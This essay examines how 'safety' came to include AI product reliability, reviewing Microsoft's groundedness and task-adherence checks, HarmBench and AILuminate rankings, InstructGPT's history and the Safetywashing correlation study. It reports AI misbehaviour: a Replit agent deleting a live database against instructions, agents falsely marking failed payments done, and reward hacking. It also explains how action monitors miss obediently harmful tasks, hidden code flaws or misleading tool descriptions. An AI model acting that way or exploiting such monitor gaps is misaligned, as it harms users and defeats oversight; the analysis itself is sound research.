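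Microsoft offers a feature that rewrites answers that the customer's source documents don't support. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* gives an example in which a user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5 percent. The source document gives a rate of 4.5 percent as of July 2024, so the software changes the answer to 4.5 percent and leaves out the date. If the rate has risen to 5 percent since then, the software has replaced a true answer with a false one. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and recent, especially in finance, but the software can't check whether they have.

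A harmful answer can also be perfectly grounded. If a user uploads a pamphlet that recommends drinking bleach as a cure and asks for its main advice, a faithful summary will score 1.0 for grounding. A separate content filter might catch the summary, but AWS's other filters skip the source document unless the developer tags it for inspection, so they may examine only what the model writes.

Groundedness detection is still useful to a business that answers questions from its own manuals and wants to know when its chatbot departs from them. Microsoft says that customers in law, medicine and finance worry about this in particular. But like OpenAI's count of factual errors, the score doesn't distinguish an invented drug dose from an invented product version number. An invented version number is one of the mistakes Microsoft uses to demonstrate the feature.

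### Would the check on agents stop a dangerous action?

Task adherence is the part of Microsoft's product most relevant to loss of control. Before an agent uses a tool, the developer's software sends Microsoft the conversation so far, a short description of each available tool, and the agent's planned action. Microsoft's service compares the planned action with what the user wanted. It returns "true" with a reason if it detects a risk, and "false" otherwise.

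In one of Microsoft's examples, a phone customer asks how much data they have used this month, and the agent prepares to change their data plan. In another, a user asks for an email to a client about a missed deadline, and the agent prepares to send it without showing the user a draft. The service should flag both actions, but it doesn't stop them itself. Microsoft's customers decide whether to block a flagged action, log it or ask a person for approval.

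Reliability and safety do overlap here. The Replit assistant that deleted a live database against instructions did what such a check is meant to catch. A working check would have saved the database if Replit had set it to block. Microsoft says that the feature "helps maintain system reliability, user trust, and safety", and that description seems fair for this kind of accident.

But the check measures obedience, so it would miss a harmful task that the agent carries out faithfully. If a user tells an agent to email 500 pensioners, pose as their bank and ask for their passwords, the agent's plan to send those emails matches the request, and the check has no mismatch to flag. The check might well flag an agent that warned the bank instead, because that agent would be departing from its task.

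Microsoft's other filters could also miss a polite fraudulent email. The standard content filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and such an email contains none of these. A customer could train a custom category for fraud, but would have to anticipate the problem first.

The check also depends on what the developer sends. If a tool called "archive records" permanently deletes them and its description doesn't mention this, the plan will look harmless. The service also returns an error for any input longer than 100,000 characters, a limit an agent running overnight could easily exceed. The developer would then have to shorten the conversation, and might remove the instruction that forbade the action.

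Subtler problems are even harder to detect. If a user asks for code and the agent deliberately writes a flaw into it, the action still matches the request. Microsoft says the service examines both the agent's choice of tool and the inputs to it, so it might detect a crude flaw. To detect a well-hidden one, it would have to analyze the code better than most reviewers do.

Microsoft has started to separate quality from safety in its newer tools for agents. ASSERT, which it released in June 2026, turns a company's written policies into test scenarios. Microsoft describes it as focused on safety and offers another tool, Rubric, for measuring quality. But Microsoft also says that ASSERT finds "safety and quality defects", so the two still overlap. Because customers supply the policies, a rule against recommending competitors could go into the same test as a rule against revealing medical records.

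### Microsoft's safety ranking

Businesses also have to choose a model. In June 2025, according to Verdict, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft would add safety to its rankings of the models on its cloud, which already covered quality, cost and throughput (roughly, speed). Liu (2025) announced that month that the safety ranking was live in preview, in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*.

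The main safety ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of prompts that ask for harmful things in seven categories, such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. Each model gets an "attack success rate", the share of prompts for which it does what the prompt asks, and the lowest rate wins. Three narrower leaderboards split the HarmBench results into standard harmful behaviour, harmful behaviour that depends on context, and copyright violations. Two more use other tests:

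- Toxigen measures how well a model recognises hate speech about 13 minority groups, including speech that never uses a slur. This is a skill, and a model could have it and still write hate speech on request.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, measures what a model knows about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Here a higher score is worse. The test doesn't show whether the model would share its knowledge with an attacker.

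Microsoft's safety ranking of models leaves out tone, instruction following and hallucination, although Microsoft calls hallucination a safety matter when it sells a filter. HarmBench's misinformation category covers falsehoods that models write on request, not hallucination. Microsoft's current documentation puts groundedness on a separate leaderboard, outside the group of safety benchmarks. Similarly, under Foundry's "risk and safety evaluations", Microsoft lists hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, jailbreaks and protected material. Liu also treats safety and quality as separate measures, plotting one against the other in a chart.

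Critics of enterprise framing should like how Microsoft labels this ranking, but the test is easy. Microsoft sends the HarmBench prompts undisguised, so the "attack success rate" only measures how often models comply with direct requests. The original HarmBench evaluation applied 16 attack methods to its prompts, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a database entry that also marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models all score so well that their results barely differ.

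Microsoft also runs HarmBench with its own guardrails switched off. This is the right way to compare models, but the score doesn't describe the filtered product that a customer would normally use. Microsoft leaves the default guardrails on for WMDP, and explains that they "don't target categories in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical security", though a buyer might have assumed that they did.

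Liu warns that no single public benchmark covers every aspect of safety, and that such tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A busy buyer will probably remember the ranking anyway.

### A harm test from a "reliability" group

AILuminate, from MLCommons, tests roughly the same thing more thoroughly. MLCommons is a nonprofit industry consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide, privacy, defamation and specialised advice.

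MLCommons tests each system on 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category, and keeps another 12,000 for practice. Some prompts imitate users who just ask for something harmful, while others imitate users who add a basic excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models then judges whether each response breaks the rules. MLCommons keeps the exact models secret because a developer who had them could use them to filter a system's responses and get a perfect score even if the system wasn't perfectly safe.

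The grades compare a system with a reference system. On MLCommons's published scale, "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference. If the reference broke the rules in 2 percent of its responses, a system would be "Good" at 1 to 3 percent and would need to get below 1 percent to be "Very Good". "Excellent" is an absolute standard of less than 0.1 percent, or fewer than 12 bad responses out of 12,000.

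No system met that standard in the results MLCommons published with a draft jailbreak test. Three of the 39 systems were rated "Very Good" on ordinary prompts, but none was rated higher than "Good" under jailbreak attack.

AILuminate doesn't measure accuracy in its category for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, where accuracy might matter most. Ghosh and colleagues tell the people who label responses to look for a disclaimer and not to judge whether the advice is true. A chatbot would pass if it recommended the wrong dose of a drug and added "consult your doctor", but fail if it gave the right dose without the disclaimer. This rule is easier to score consistently, but it is poorly suited to protecting patients.

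Each category has the same number of prompts and every violation counts equally, so a missing disclaimer on tax advice affects the overall grade as much as help with nerve gas. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, and for a buyer concerned about weapons, the weapons grade is a better guide than the overall one.

All of this tests for harmful content, but the group behind it no longer has "safety" in its name. The group's mission was to support "AI safety tests", according to MLCommons' *AI Safety Working Group*, and is now to support "AI risk and reliability tests", according to its current page, *AI Risk & Reliability*. The group made the change in 2024. Its website already used the new name when MLCommons was promising version 1.0 for later that year, and so did the launch announcement that December, which insideHPC carried as *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

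MLCommons gave no reason for the change on the group's website, and the work hardly changed. The group still has the same four tasks, collects "safety tests" and calls its products "AI safety benchmarks". This reverses enterprise framing by putting measures of harm under the heading of reliability. Anyone counting how often companies say "safety" would have recorded a decline while the tests were getting better. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the makers of the 2024 prototype listed ways it could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on those problems for version 1.0.

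MLCommons has planned a broader test for agents that adds correctness. MLCommons (2025) announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others would help write a standard for "agent reliability", intended for managers deciding whether to launch an agent that can place orders or issue refunds. Its four parts are correctness, safety, security and control. As in the work of Rabanser and colleagues, safety is part of reliability, but it has its own heading. A manager could see that an agent was usually right about refunds but easy to hijack.

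### What is left for the buyer to test

These products are good at catching common failures of business chatbots. A filter can stop most slurs. A groundedness check would probably have caught the Air Canada chatbot's mistake if it had the airline's real policy as its source. A task adherence check can stop an agent from emailing a client too early, and both rankings can expose a model that gives out bomb recipes on request.

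These tools are much weaker against someone who keeps trying. AILuminate's main test uses one prompt and one response, and Ghosh and colleagues say that neither of their imaginary users is an expert who adapts to the model's replies. Real attackers can keep trying for hours. Microsoft also warns that customers can't use Content Safety to detect illegal images of child exploitation, and its groundedness detector works only in English.

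Neither ranking tests for deception, reward hacking or resistance to human control. Suppose a company wants an agent to process supplier payments overnight. The top model in Microsoft's safety ranking will rarely comply with openly harmful requests, but the company's accountants are unlikely to make any. They need to know whether the agent would report a failed payment or mark it as done. To find out, the company would have to read the developer's system card or run its own trial.

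## How did "safety" and "alignment" come to cover product quality?

Researchers grouped unreliable behaviour with dangerous behaviour years before Microsoft or Google sold hallucination filters. Some wanted problems they could study on the systems of the time, and others wanted a definition of "alignment" broad enough to test. Separately, companies that moderated online forums judged content by whether it complied with a policy. By the time businesses began buying chatbots, "safety" and "alignment" could already refer to accuracy, politeness and obedience.

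### Accident research

In 2016, public discussion of AI accidents often concerned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argued that studying practical faults in ordinary machine learning was usually more productive. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by poor design, so a fault counted as an accident only if it did harm.

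"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that saves time, or try a new mopping technique on an electrical outlet. It might also engage in reward hacking by covering a mess so that it no longer sees it. The problem closest to reliability is distributional shift, when a system meets conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals might use them in an office.

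Amodei and colleagues wanted a model in unfamiliar conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. Neither requirement is specific to harm, and both would suit a dictation app as well as a medical device. Harm comes up only in the examples, such as a wrong diagnosis that the software gives so confidently that no doctor checks it. But a researcher can make speech recognition work in noisy rooms without knowing whether the customer is an ambulance service or a podcaster, so the condition about harm is easy to forget.

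The paper also sorts problems by where in the design process they arise, so a fault falls into the same category whether it ruins a carpet or overloads a power grid. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe compared three of the categories with real cases, looking particularly for aspects that such frameworks fail to address.

The 2016 paper therefore included everyday machine-learning errors in "AI safety" if they caused damage. Chatbots were not a high priority, because Amodei and colleagues expected systems that only make recommendations to people to have "relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with machines that control industrial processes.

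### Moderating forums

Content moderation contributed the idea that content is safe when it follows the rules. When Microsoft released Azure AI Content Safety as a standalone product in 2023, Eric Boyd, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had moderated content for decades, from Xbox forums to Bing. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* says the new service built on that experience and on an older product, Azure Content Moderator.

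A forum moderator has to judge whether a post breaks the forum's rules, which vary between forums, but doesn't have to predict whether it will hurt anyone. Microsoft's software gave each item a severity score and let customers decide what to block, so a gaming company could allow more violent language than a school. South Australia's education department used the software in a chatbot trial with nearly 1,500 students, and the official in charge of the department's digital architecture called the software a "must-have". Shell used it to check whether an internal chatbot complied with company policy.

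Microsoft's launch announcement listed hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but not groundedness detection or task adherence. Adding those checks later was probably easy, because a safety filter that compares outputs with a customer's rules can check for contradictions with the product manual in the same way.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The largest change in the meaning of "alignment" came from Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless" (HHH).

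"Helpful," "honest" and "harmless" were each defined broadly. A helpful assistant does the task concisely, asks for details it needs, and suggests a better approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80 percent of the time when it claims to be 80 percent confident. A harmless one avoids offensive remarks, takes care with consequential advice, and politely refuses to help build a bomb. Alignment had come to include instruction following, hallucination and tone, along with refusing dangerous requests.

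Askell and colleagues defined "alignment" broadly because the three criteria were easy to remember and because testers could then ask the model almost anything, which made measurement easier. They also considered the evaluation of existing models "an essential safety project". They shared the worry that aligning extremely capable AI would be a different kind of problem, but thought the best preparation was to align the models they had. If they kept failing, they thought, that would itself be an argument for more alignment research and more caution.

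That is a reasonable research strategy, but it depends on ordinary failures teaching researchers something about extraordinary ones. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), calls its definition pragmatic and raises the concern that its methods might make models aligned only "on the surface".

An appendix to the 2021 paper defines alignment more exactly, as the degree to which two agents agree in their ranking of possible outcomes. A footnote adds that a perfectly aligned agent can still let someone down because it is mistaken about the world. An assistant that ranks outcomes as its user does but hallucinates a date is therefore fully aligned by this definition, though it falls short by the HHH definition because accuracy is the most basic part of honesty.

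The appendix reduces the gap by saying that an honest assistant will always *try* to convey accurate information. But testing whether a model is trying is much harder than testing whether its answer is right, so anyone who turns HHH into a score will be tempted to count errors instead.

Askell and colleagues also considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to human feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. They compared it to corrigibility, an AI's tendency to accept correction. Adding "handleable" would have made human control more prominent, but it would still have grouped an assistant that resists correction with one that misunderstands a request for a spreadsheet.

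### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied "alignment" to a commercial product. GPT-3, its main language model at the time, had learned to continue text rather than do what someone asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with more ideas for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that models producing "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful" outputs were "not aligned with their users".

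They trained a replacement, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences.
3. OpenAI trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

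The reward model gives each answer a single number, and the difference between two answers' numbers predicts how likely a person is to prefer one over the other. The number doesn't record whether people disliked an answer because it was false, rude or dangerous, so product quality and safety went into the same training signal.

Contractors also recorded quality and safety on the same form. They rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults that included hallucination, violent content, harmful advice, and being "inappropriate for customer assistant". An earlier version asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text, and relied on more specific substitutes, including the one about customer assistants. This solved a measurement problem,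 but it replaced a question about harm with questions that are partly about good service.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. In tasks such as summarizing, where the model should use only the text it is given, the rate of invented information fell from 41 percent to 21 percent. Most of the clearly dangerous faults on the form were too rare to show a significant difference. The models did improve at following instructions, inventing less and suiting a customer assistant. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that these improvements suggested the models were "more reliable and easier to control". One example of control was keeping an answer to two paragraphs.

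In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT was now the default for its business customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. Its paragraph on measuring the models' safety lists fewer falsehoods, less toxicity, fewer invented facts and "more appropriate outputs". OpenAI had therefore been treating invented facts as a safety matter for three years when it put hallucination on its safety page.

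Both documents acknowledge the conflict between obedience and safety. When researchers told the models to write toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps their tendency to follow harmful instructions, and OpenAI warned that the training might make misuse easier.

Even so, there were good arguments for calling the work alignment research. It let researchers test their methods on real customers and learn from the results, and the same technique was part of several proposals for controlling superhuman AI. It also took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues hoped that companies would adopt alignment methods more readily if the methods didn't make products worse.

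In a footnote, they distinguished their work from ordinary product development by its purpose. They wrote that companies often train models on human feedback, but to improve performance on their own business task rather than to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. That may have been a fair account of their motives, but a customer who saw only the scores could not have told the two purposes apart.

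### Is this concept creep?

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. The concept expanded horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague, and vertically to milder acts, including ones that nobody intended or repeated.

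Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of safety in AI has crept beyond the engineers' baseline of harm to health, property and the environment. They describe a horizontal creep to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice from biased hiring software and existential risk from a superintelligent AI escaping human control. They also describe a vertical creep to less severe harms, and their main example is wellbeing. Engineers traditionally worried about death, injury and severe psychological damage, while AI researchers now also worry about chatbots that make people anxious or dependent.

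Product quality is not among these examples, and only some of it fits.

| Failure | Likely harm | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose | Injury or death | The original baseline |
| A chatbot is cold to a distressed user | Worse distress | Vertical creep |
| A chatbot invents a refund rule | A few hundred dollars | Vertical creep, if lost money counts as damage to property |
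| A chatbot gives the wrong year for a film | Usually none | Neither |
| A chatbot lectures someone who asked for malware | None worth counting | Neither |

The last two failures don't fit either kind of creep, because creep adds new or milder harms and these failures need not harm anyone. If the irritation of being lectured counted as a very small harm to wellbeing, a slow website would count as a safety hazard too.

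A better explanation for these cases is that people came to treat a convenient measure of harm as the harm itself. Some false statements do harm, and counting all of them is much easier than finding out what happened to everyone who believed one. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar substitution when they stopped asking contractors about potential harm. After a company has reported the count under "safety" for a few years, its staff may forget that most of the errors were harmless.

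Fearnley and Habli's history is awkward for critics who say enterprise framing lets reliability crowd out graver risks. It treats loss of control to a superintelligent AI as an addition to the concept of safety, and lists robustness and reliability among the ordinary subjects of technical AI safety research. It also cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who make almost the opposite complaint, that attention to existential risk may have overshadowed decades of work on "robust and reliable AI systems".

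How to classify existential risk is debatable, since human extinction would kill a great many people, and death is the oldest concern in safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli reply in effect that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which is a new kind of concern. Either way, critics need to show that the narrower usage of "safety" is more useful, because they can't win the argument by claiming it was the original one.

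Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but one of the two benefits they see is that people who manage risk look at more of what can go wrong, including how users and institutions behave around the software. This is a good reason to care about some hallucinations. A false answer about a drug interaction is more dangerous if the chatbot sounds certain and the patient has learned to trust it, and a test of the model alone might miss that.

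The other benefit concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. As "safety" covers more, developers have to specify which harms they mean and for whom they have reduced the risk. This also helps test whether a product quality problem is a safety problem. A developer could write a convincing safety case about invented drug doses in a hospital, but would struggle to write one about preachy refusals because it is hard to identify anyone they harm.

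The broad use of "safety" has caused confusion and quarrels within the field. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace-safety agency responsible for discrimination as well. Both objected to including social harms, but the objection is stronger against product quality, which may involve no harm at all. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept becomes useless in practice, and that confusing safety with other properties can enable safetywashing.

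### What businesses wanted

Customers have given companies strong reasons to reduce false statements, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known example. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners explains that this meant Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. The airline lost even though its chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, according to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) quotes the tribunal's finding that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate".

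That ruling could lead any company with a chatbot to pay for better accuracy, but it doesn't explain why a company would call accuracy "safety", since the tribunal's finding was about care and accuracy. Lawyers who advise businesses can also describe the problem without using the word. Foley's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, from September 2025, lists most of the risks under headings such as brand reputation, financial losses and legal liability. A separate heading, "Safety and Personal Injury Risks", covers robots, wrong medication doses and bad advice about mixing chemicals, which is roughly what an engineer would count as safety.

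Procurement and insurance may have encouraged the broader usage. If a buyer's questionnaire has a single question about "AI safety", the seller has an incentive to include its product's hallucination rate in the answer. An insurer that covers chatbot mistakes has to pay for refunds the chatbot wrongly promised as well as for injuries, and might want one assessment of both risks. These are plausible inferences about how buyers and insurers would behave, but they aren't evidence that either group changed the vocabulary.

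Executives' own statements are better evidence. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), a December Fortune profile, reports that Anthropic's executives consider Claude's reliability as a business tool essentially inseparable from the company's emphasis on safety. Chief executive Dario Amodei, also the first author of the 2016 accident paper, spoke of "synergies" between safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. Kate Jensen, who runs the company's Americas operation, said that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and asked, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

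Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the same connection that month in an interview with WIRED (*Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said, and compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. She said customers know the product "doesn't hallucinate as much" and "doesn't produce harmful content", and asked why they would choose a competitor that scored lower.

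The crash-test comparison works well for hallucination, because a business that buys an unreliable chatbot suffers from its mistakes, just as a person who buys an unsafe car may be in the crash. It works less well for misuse, because if a stranger uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the model's other customers lose nothing. We should therefore expect the market to reward reliability more than protection against misuse, although a scandal over either can hurt the seller.

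Daniela Amodei acknowledged part of this difference in an interview at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June. She called "AI safety" an overloaded term that had become "a catchall", and said that businesses had never asked for Claude to hallucinate more. Until recently, she thought, safety and commercial interests had been completely aligned. But Anthropic was now holding back a new class of model because of the danger of cyberattacks, while customers were asking for access. Customers and safety teams both want fewer hallucinations, but their interests conflict when customers want immediate access to a dangerous model.

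It is also unclear how many sales come from safety, in any sense of the word. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's safety-first positioning had reassured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'. But Kahn attributes much of Claude's success with businesses to better performance, especially in writing code. He also reports that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed the company towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure, so the reassurance probably mattered to some buyers.

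### One team, one pipeline, one buyer

A more innocent explanation is that the same people often deal with all these failures using the same tools. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, gives its AI agents a "Trust Layer" that detects toxic language, removes personal data and grounds answers in the customer's documents. Selling all three together makes sense because the same manager will be blamed if the chatbot insults a customer, leaks an address or invents a discount.

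Research teams group failures for the same reason. Askell and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and honesty through a chat interface, and noted that a very similar interface would work for testing harmful behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues also argued that the failures had a common cause, which was that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages rather than to follow instructions "helpfully and safely". If the same flaw in training produces both insults and invented facts, it makes sense for one team to work on it.

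But measures can share a pipeline and still have different names. In *Less Hallucinations, More Trust*, Salesforce promises that the layer will make interactions "safe, consistent, and reliable", using a separate word for each property. Practical convenience explains why a company would put these measures on one dashboard, but not why it would label that dashboard "safety".

### Documented motives and inferred ones

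The documented motives are mostly about research. Askell and colleagues wanted a definition that was memorable and easy to test, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted to try alignment methods on real products. The timing also makes it less likely that HHH had a sales motive. Dario Amodei told Kahn that when Anthropic started, its founders had no idea how they would make money. He had also been linking robustness to safety since 2016, when he worked at Google. In a later talk at CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, he again described making models predictable as "systems safety" and treated people's use of them as a separate concern.

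Commercial motives are easier to see in InstructGPT. OpenAI trained it largely on prompts from users of its commercial service, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were "implicitly aligning to what customers think is valuable". They added that customers' interests can conflict with those of their own users, for example when a business wants to maximize the time people spend on its platform.

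The statements from Anthropic's executives show that by 2025 they saw reliability and safety as a joint selling point. The statements don't show that anyone chose the word "safety" to make ordinary quality control sound more important, or to draw attention away from misuse and loss of control. That accusation is inferred from incentives, which are real, but people who sincerely believed that reliability was part of safety would have told customers much the same things.

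## Does a better safety score show that a model is safer?

A model's safety score can rise because the model does less harm, or only because it knows more and writes better. Developers usually release a new model because it is more capable than the last, so both explanations are often plausible. To separate them, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models in *Safetywashing* and found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. On those benchmarks, a developer could report progress on safety just by training a bigger model.

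### Separating safety from capability

Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that the models' average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the others.
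3. Combine each model's 12 rescaled scores into a single capability score.
4. Calculate how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matches their ranking on capability.

The capability score in step 3 is a weighted sum, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. Ren and colleagues chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. This score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks, because a model that is good at medical questions, for example, is usually good at mathematics too. It ranged from −7.56 for a tiny version of Qwen1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, the most capable model in the main analysis.

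Step 4 uses Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on safety. Squaring the difference between each model's two ranks and adding the results gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9, where 5 is the number of models and 24 is 5² − 1. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

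Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 is 90 percent. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. They call correlations below 40 percent low.

### Which safety tests track capability?

Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher score always meant a safer result. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models looked safer.

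| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| IFEval | Following simple instructions, such as a word count | 57.8% |
| HaluEval | Recognising hallucinations in text | 56.7% |
| RuLES, red team | Keeping to rules when a user tries to get round them | 16.1% |
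| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusing openly harmful requests | −18.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical security | Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models avoided more misconceptions on TruthfulQA, but on WMDP they also showed more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A company that had simply trained a larger model would therefore appear to have made its model safer if it published only the TruthfulQA score, and more dangerous if it published only the WMDP score. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 83.1 percent with the computing power used in training, among the models for which Ren and colleagues had estimates.

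Researchers have used MT-Bench to measure "alignment". It consists of 80 conversations, and an AI grader scores the answers by how much people would like them. People like knowledgeable answers, so a smarter model gets a higher "alignment" score. InstructGPT's training signal had the same problem.

Instruction following correlated moderately with capability when the instruction was to include a keyword or write a certain number of words, but only weakly when a user tried to talk the model out of a rule. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy test is closer to the second situation. A company would therefore have a stronger argument for calling resistance to rule-breaking a distinct safety property than for calling general obedience one.

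The evidence on hallucination is weaker than Ren and colleagues' summary suggests. They conclude that hallucination tests are generally prone to safetywashing, but HaluEval's correlations ranged from 18.4 percent for question answering to 89.1 percent for dialogue. The question-answering result is well below their threshold for a low correlation. HaluEval also tests whether a model can spot invented statements rather than whether it invents them itself.

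When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions, their truthfulness scores had a 32.8 percent correlation with capability. A model can score well on that measure by saying "I have no comment". When the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9 percent.

By this standard, Microsoft's safety ranking of models looks quite good. Its main component is HarmBench with direct requests, on which more capable models did, if anything, slightly worse. A developer therefore probably couldn't improve its model's ranking just by making the model more capable. However, the test is too easy to distinguish between the best models.

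### Confident and wrong

Calibration shows most clearly how one score can mix safety with capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Take two invented models that answer the same questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence it claims | 70% | 100% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
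| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. B's is 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. B gets the better (lower) score although it is overconfident and A is perfectly calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy.

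B is right more often, but it is just as certain when it is wrong, so a doctor who relied on its stated confidence would never know when to check its answers. Ren and colleagues found that, among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while a purer measure of calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation. Both measures are in common use, and a company could honestly report either as "calibration".

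### How far can anyone trust these correlations?

The exact figures are uncertain. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 57.8 percent is consistent with a true value of very roughly 25 to 79 percent. Even that range assumes the models are independent, but eight of them are different sizes of Qwen1.5. The very strong correlations, such as those for WMDP, are more reliable than the moderate ones.

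The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o. Developers have since changed how they train models, so a property that once improved with size might now depend more on training. Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking the correlations as training techniques change.

The study also compares different models, so it can't show why a particular model improved. A developer might cut hallucinations by teaching a model to admit ignorance, without making it smarter. That would be real progress, even on a benchmark that usually tracks capability. The obvious way to detect it is to test the same model before and after the change.

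Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers can rely on such good practice, because people ignore it once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is Google's use of BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ includes ambiguous questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. It also has a comparison set whose questions state the answer, so that set mostly tests reading, and its correlation with capability was 76.8 percent. Google still reported scores on this set as a safety result for its Gemma models.

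This kind of mistake doesn't require bad intentions. Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing sometimes comes from public relations, and sometimes from researchers presenting capability work as safety work to win grants. They also describe "safety by association", in which people assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety. They didn't measure how common any of these is, so we can't tell from their account what motivated the companies.

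### Does it matter why the score improved?

If a hospital switched to a model that invents half as many drug doses, its patients would be safer, even if the developer had only trained a larger model. So a property of a model can improve with capability and still matter for safety.

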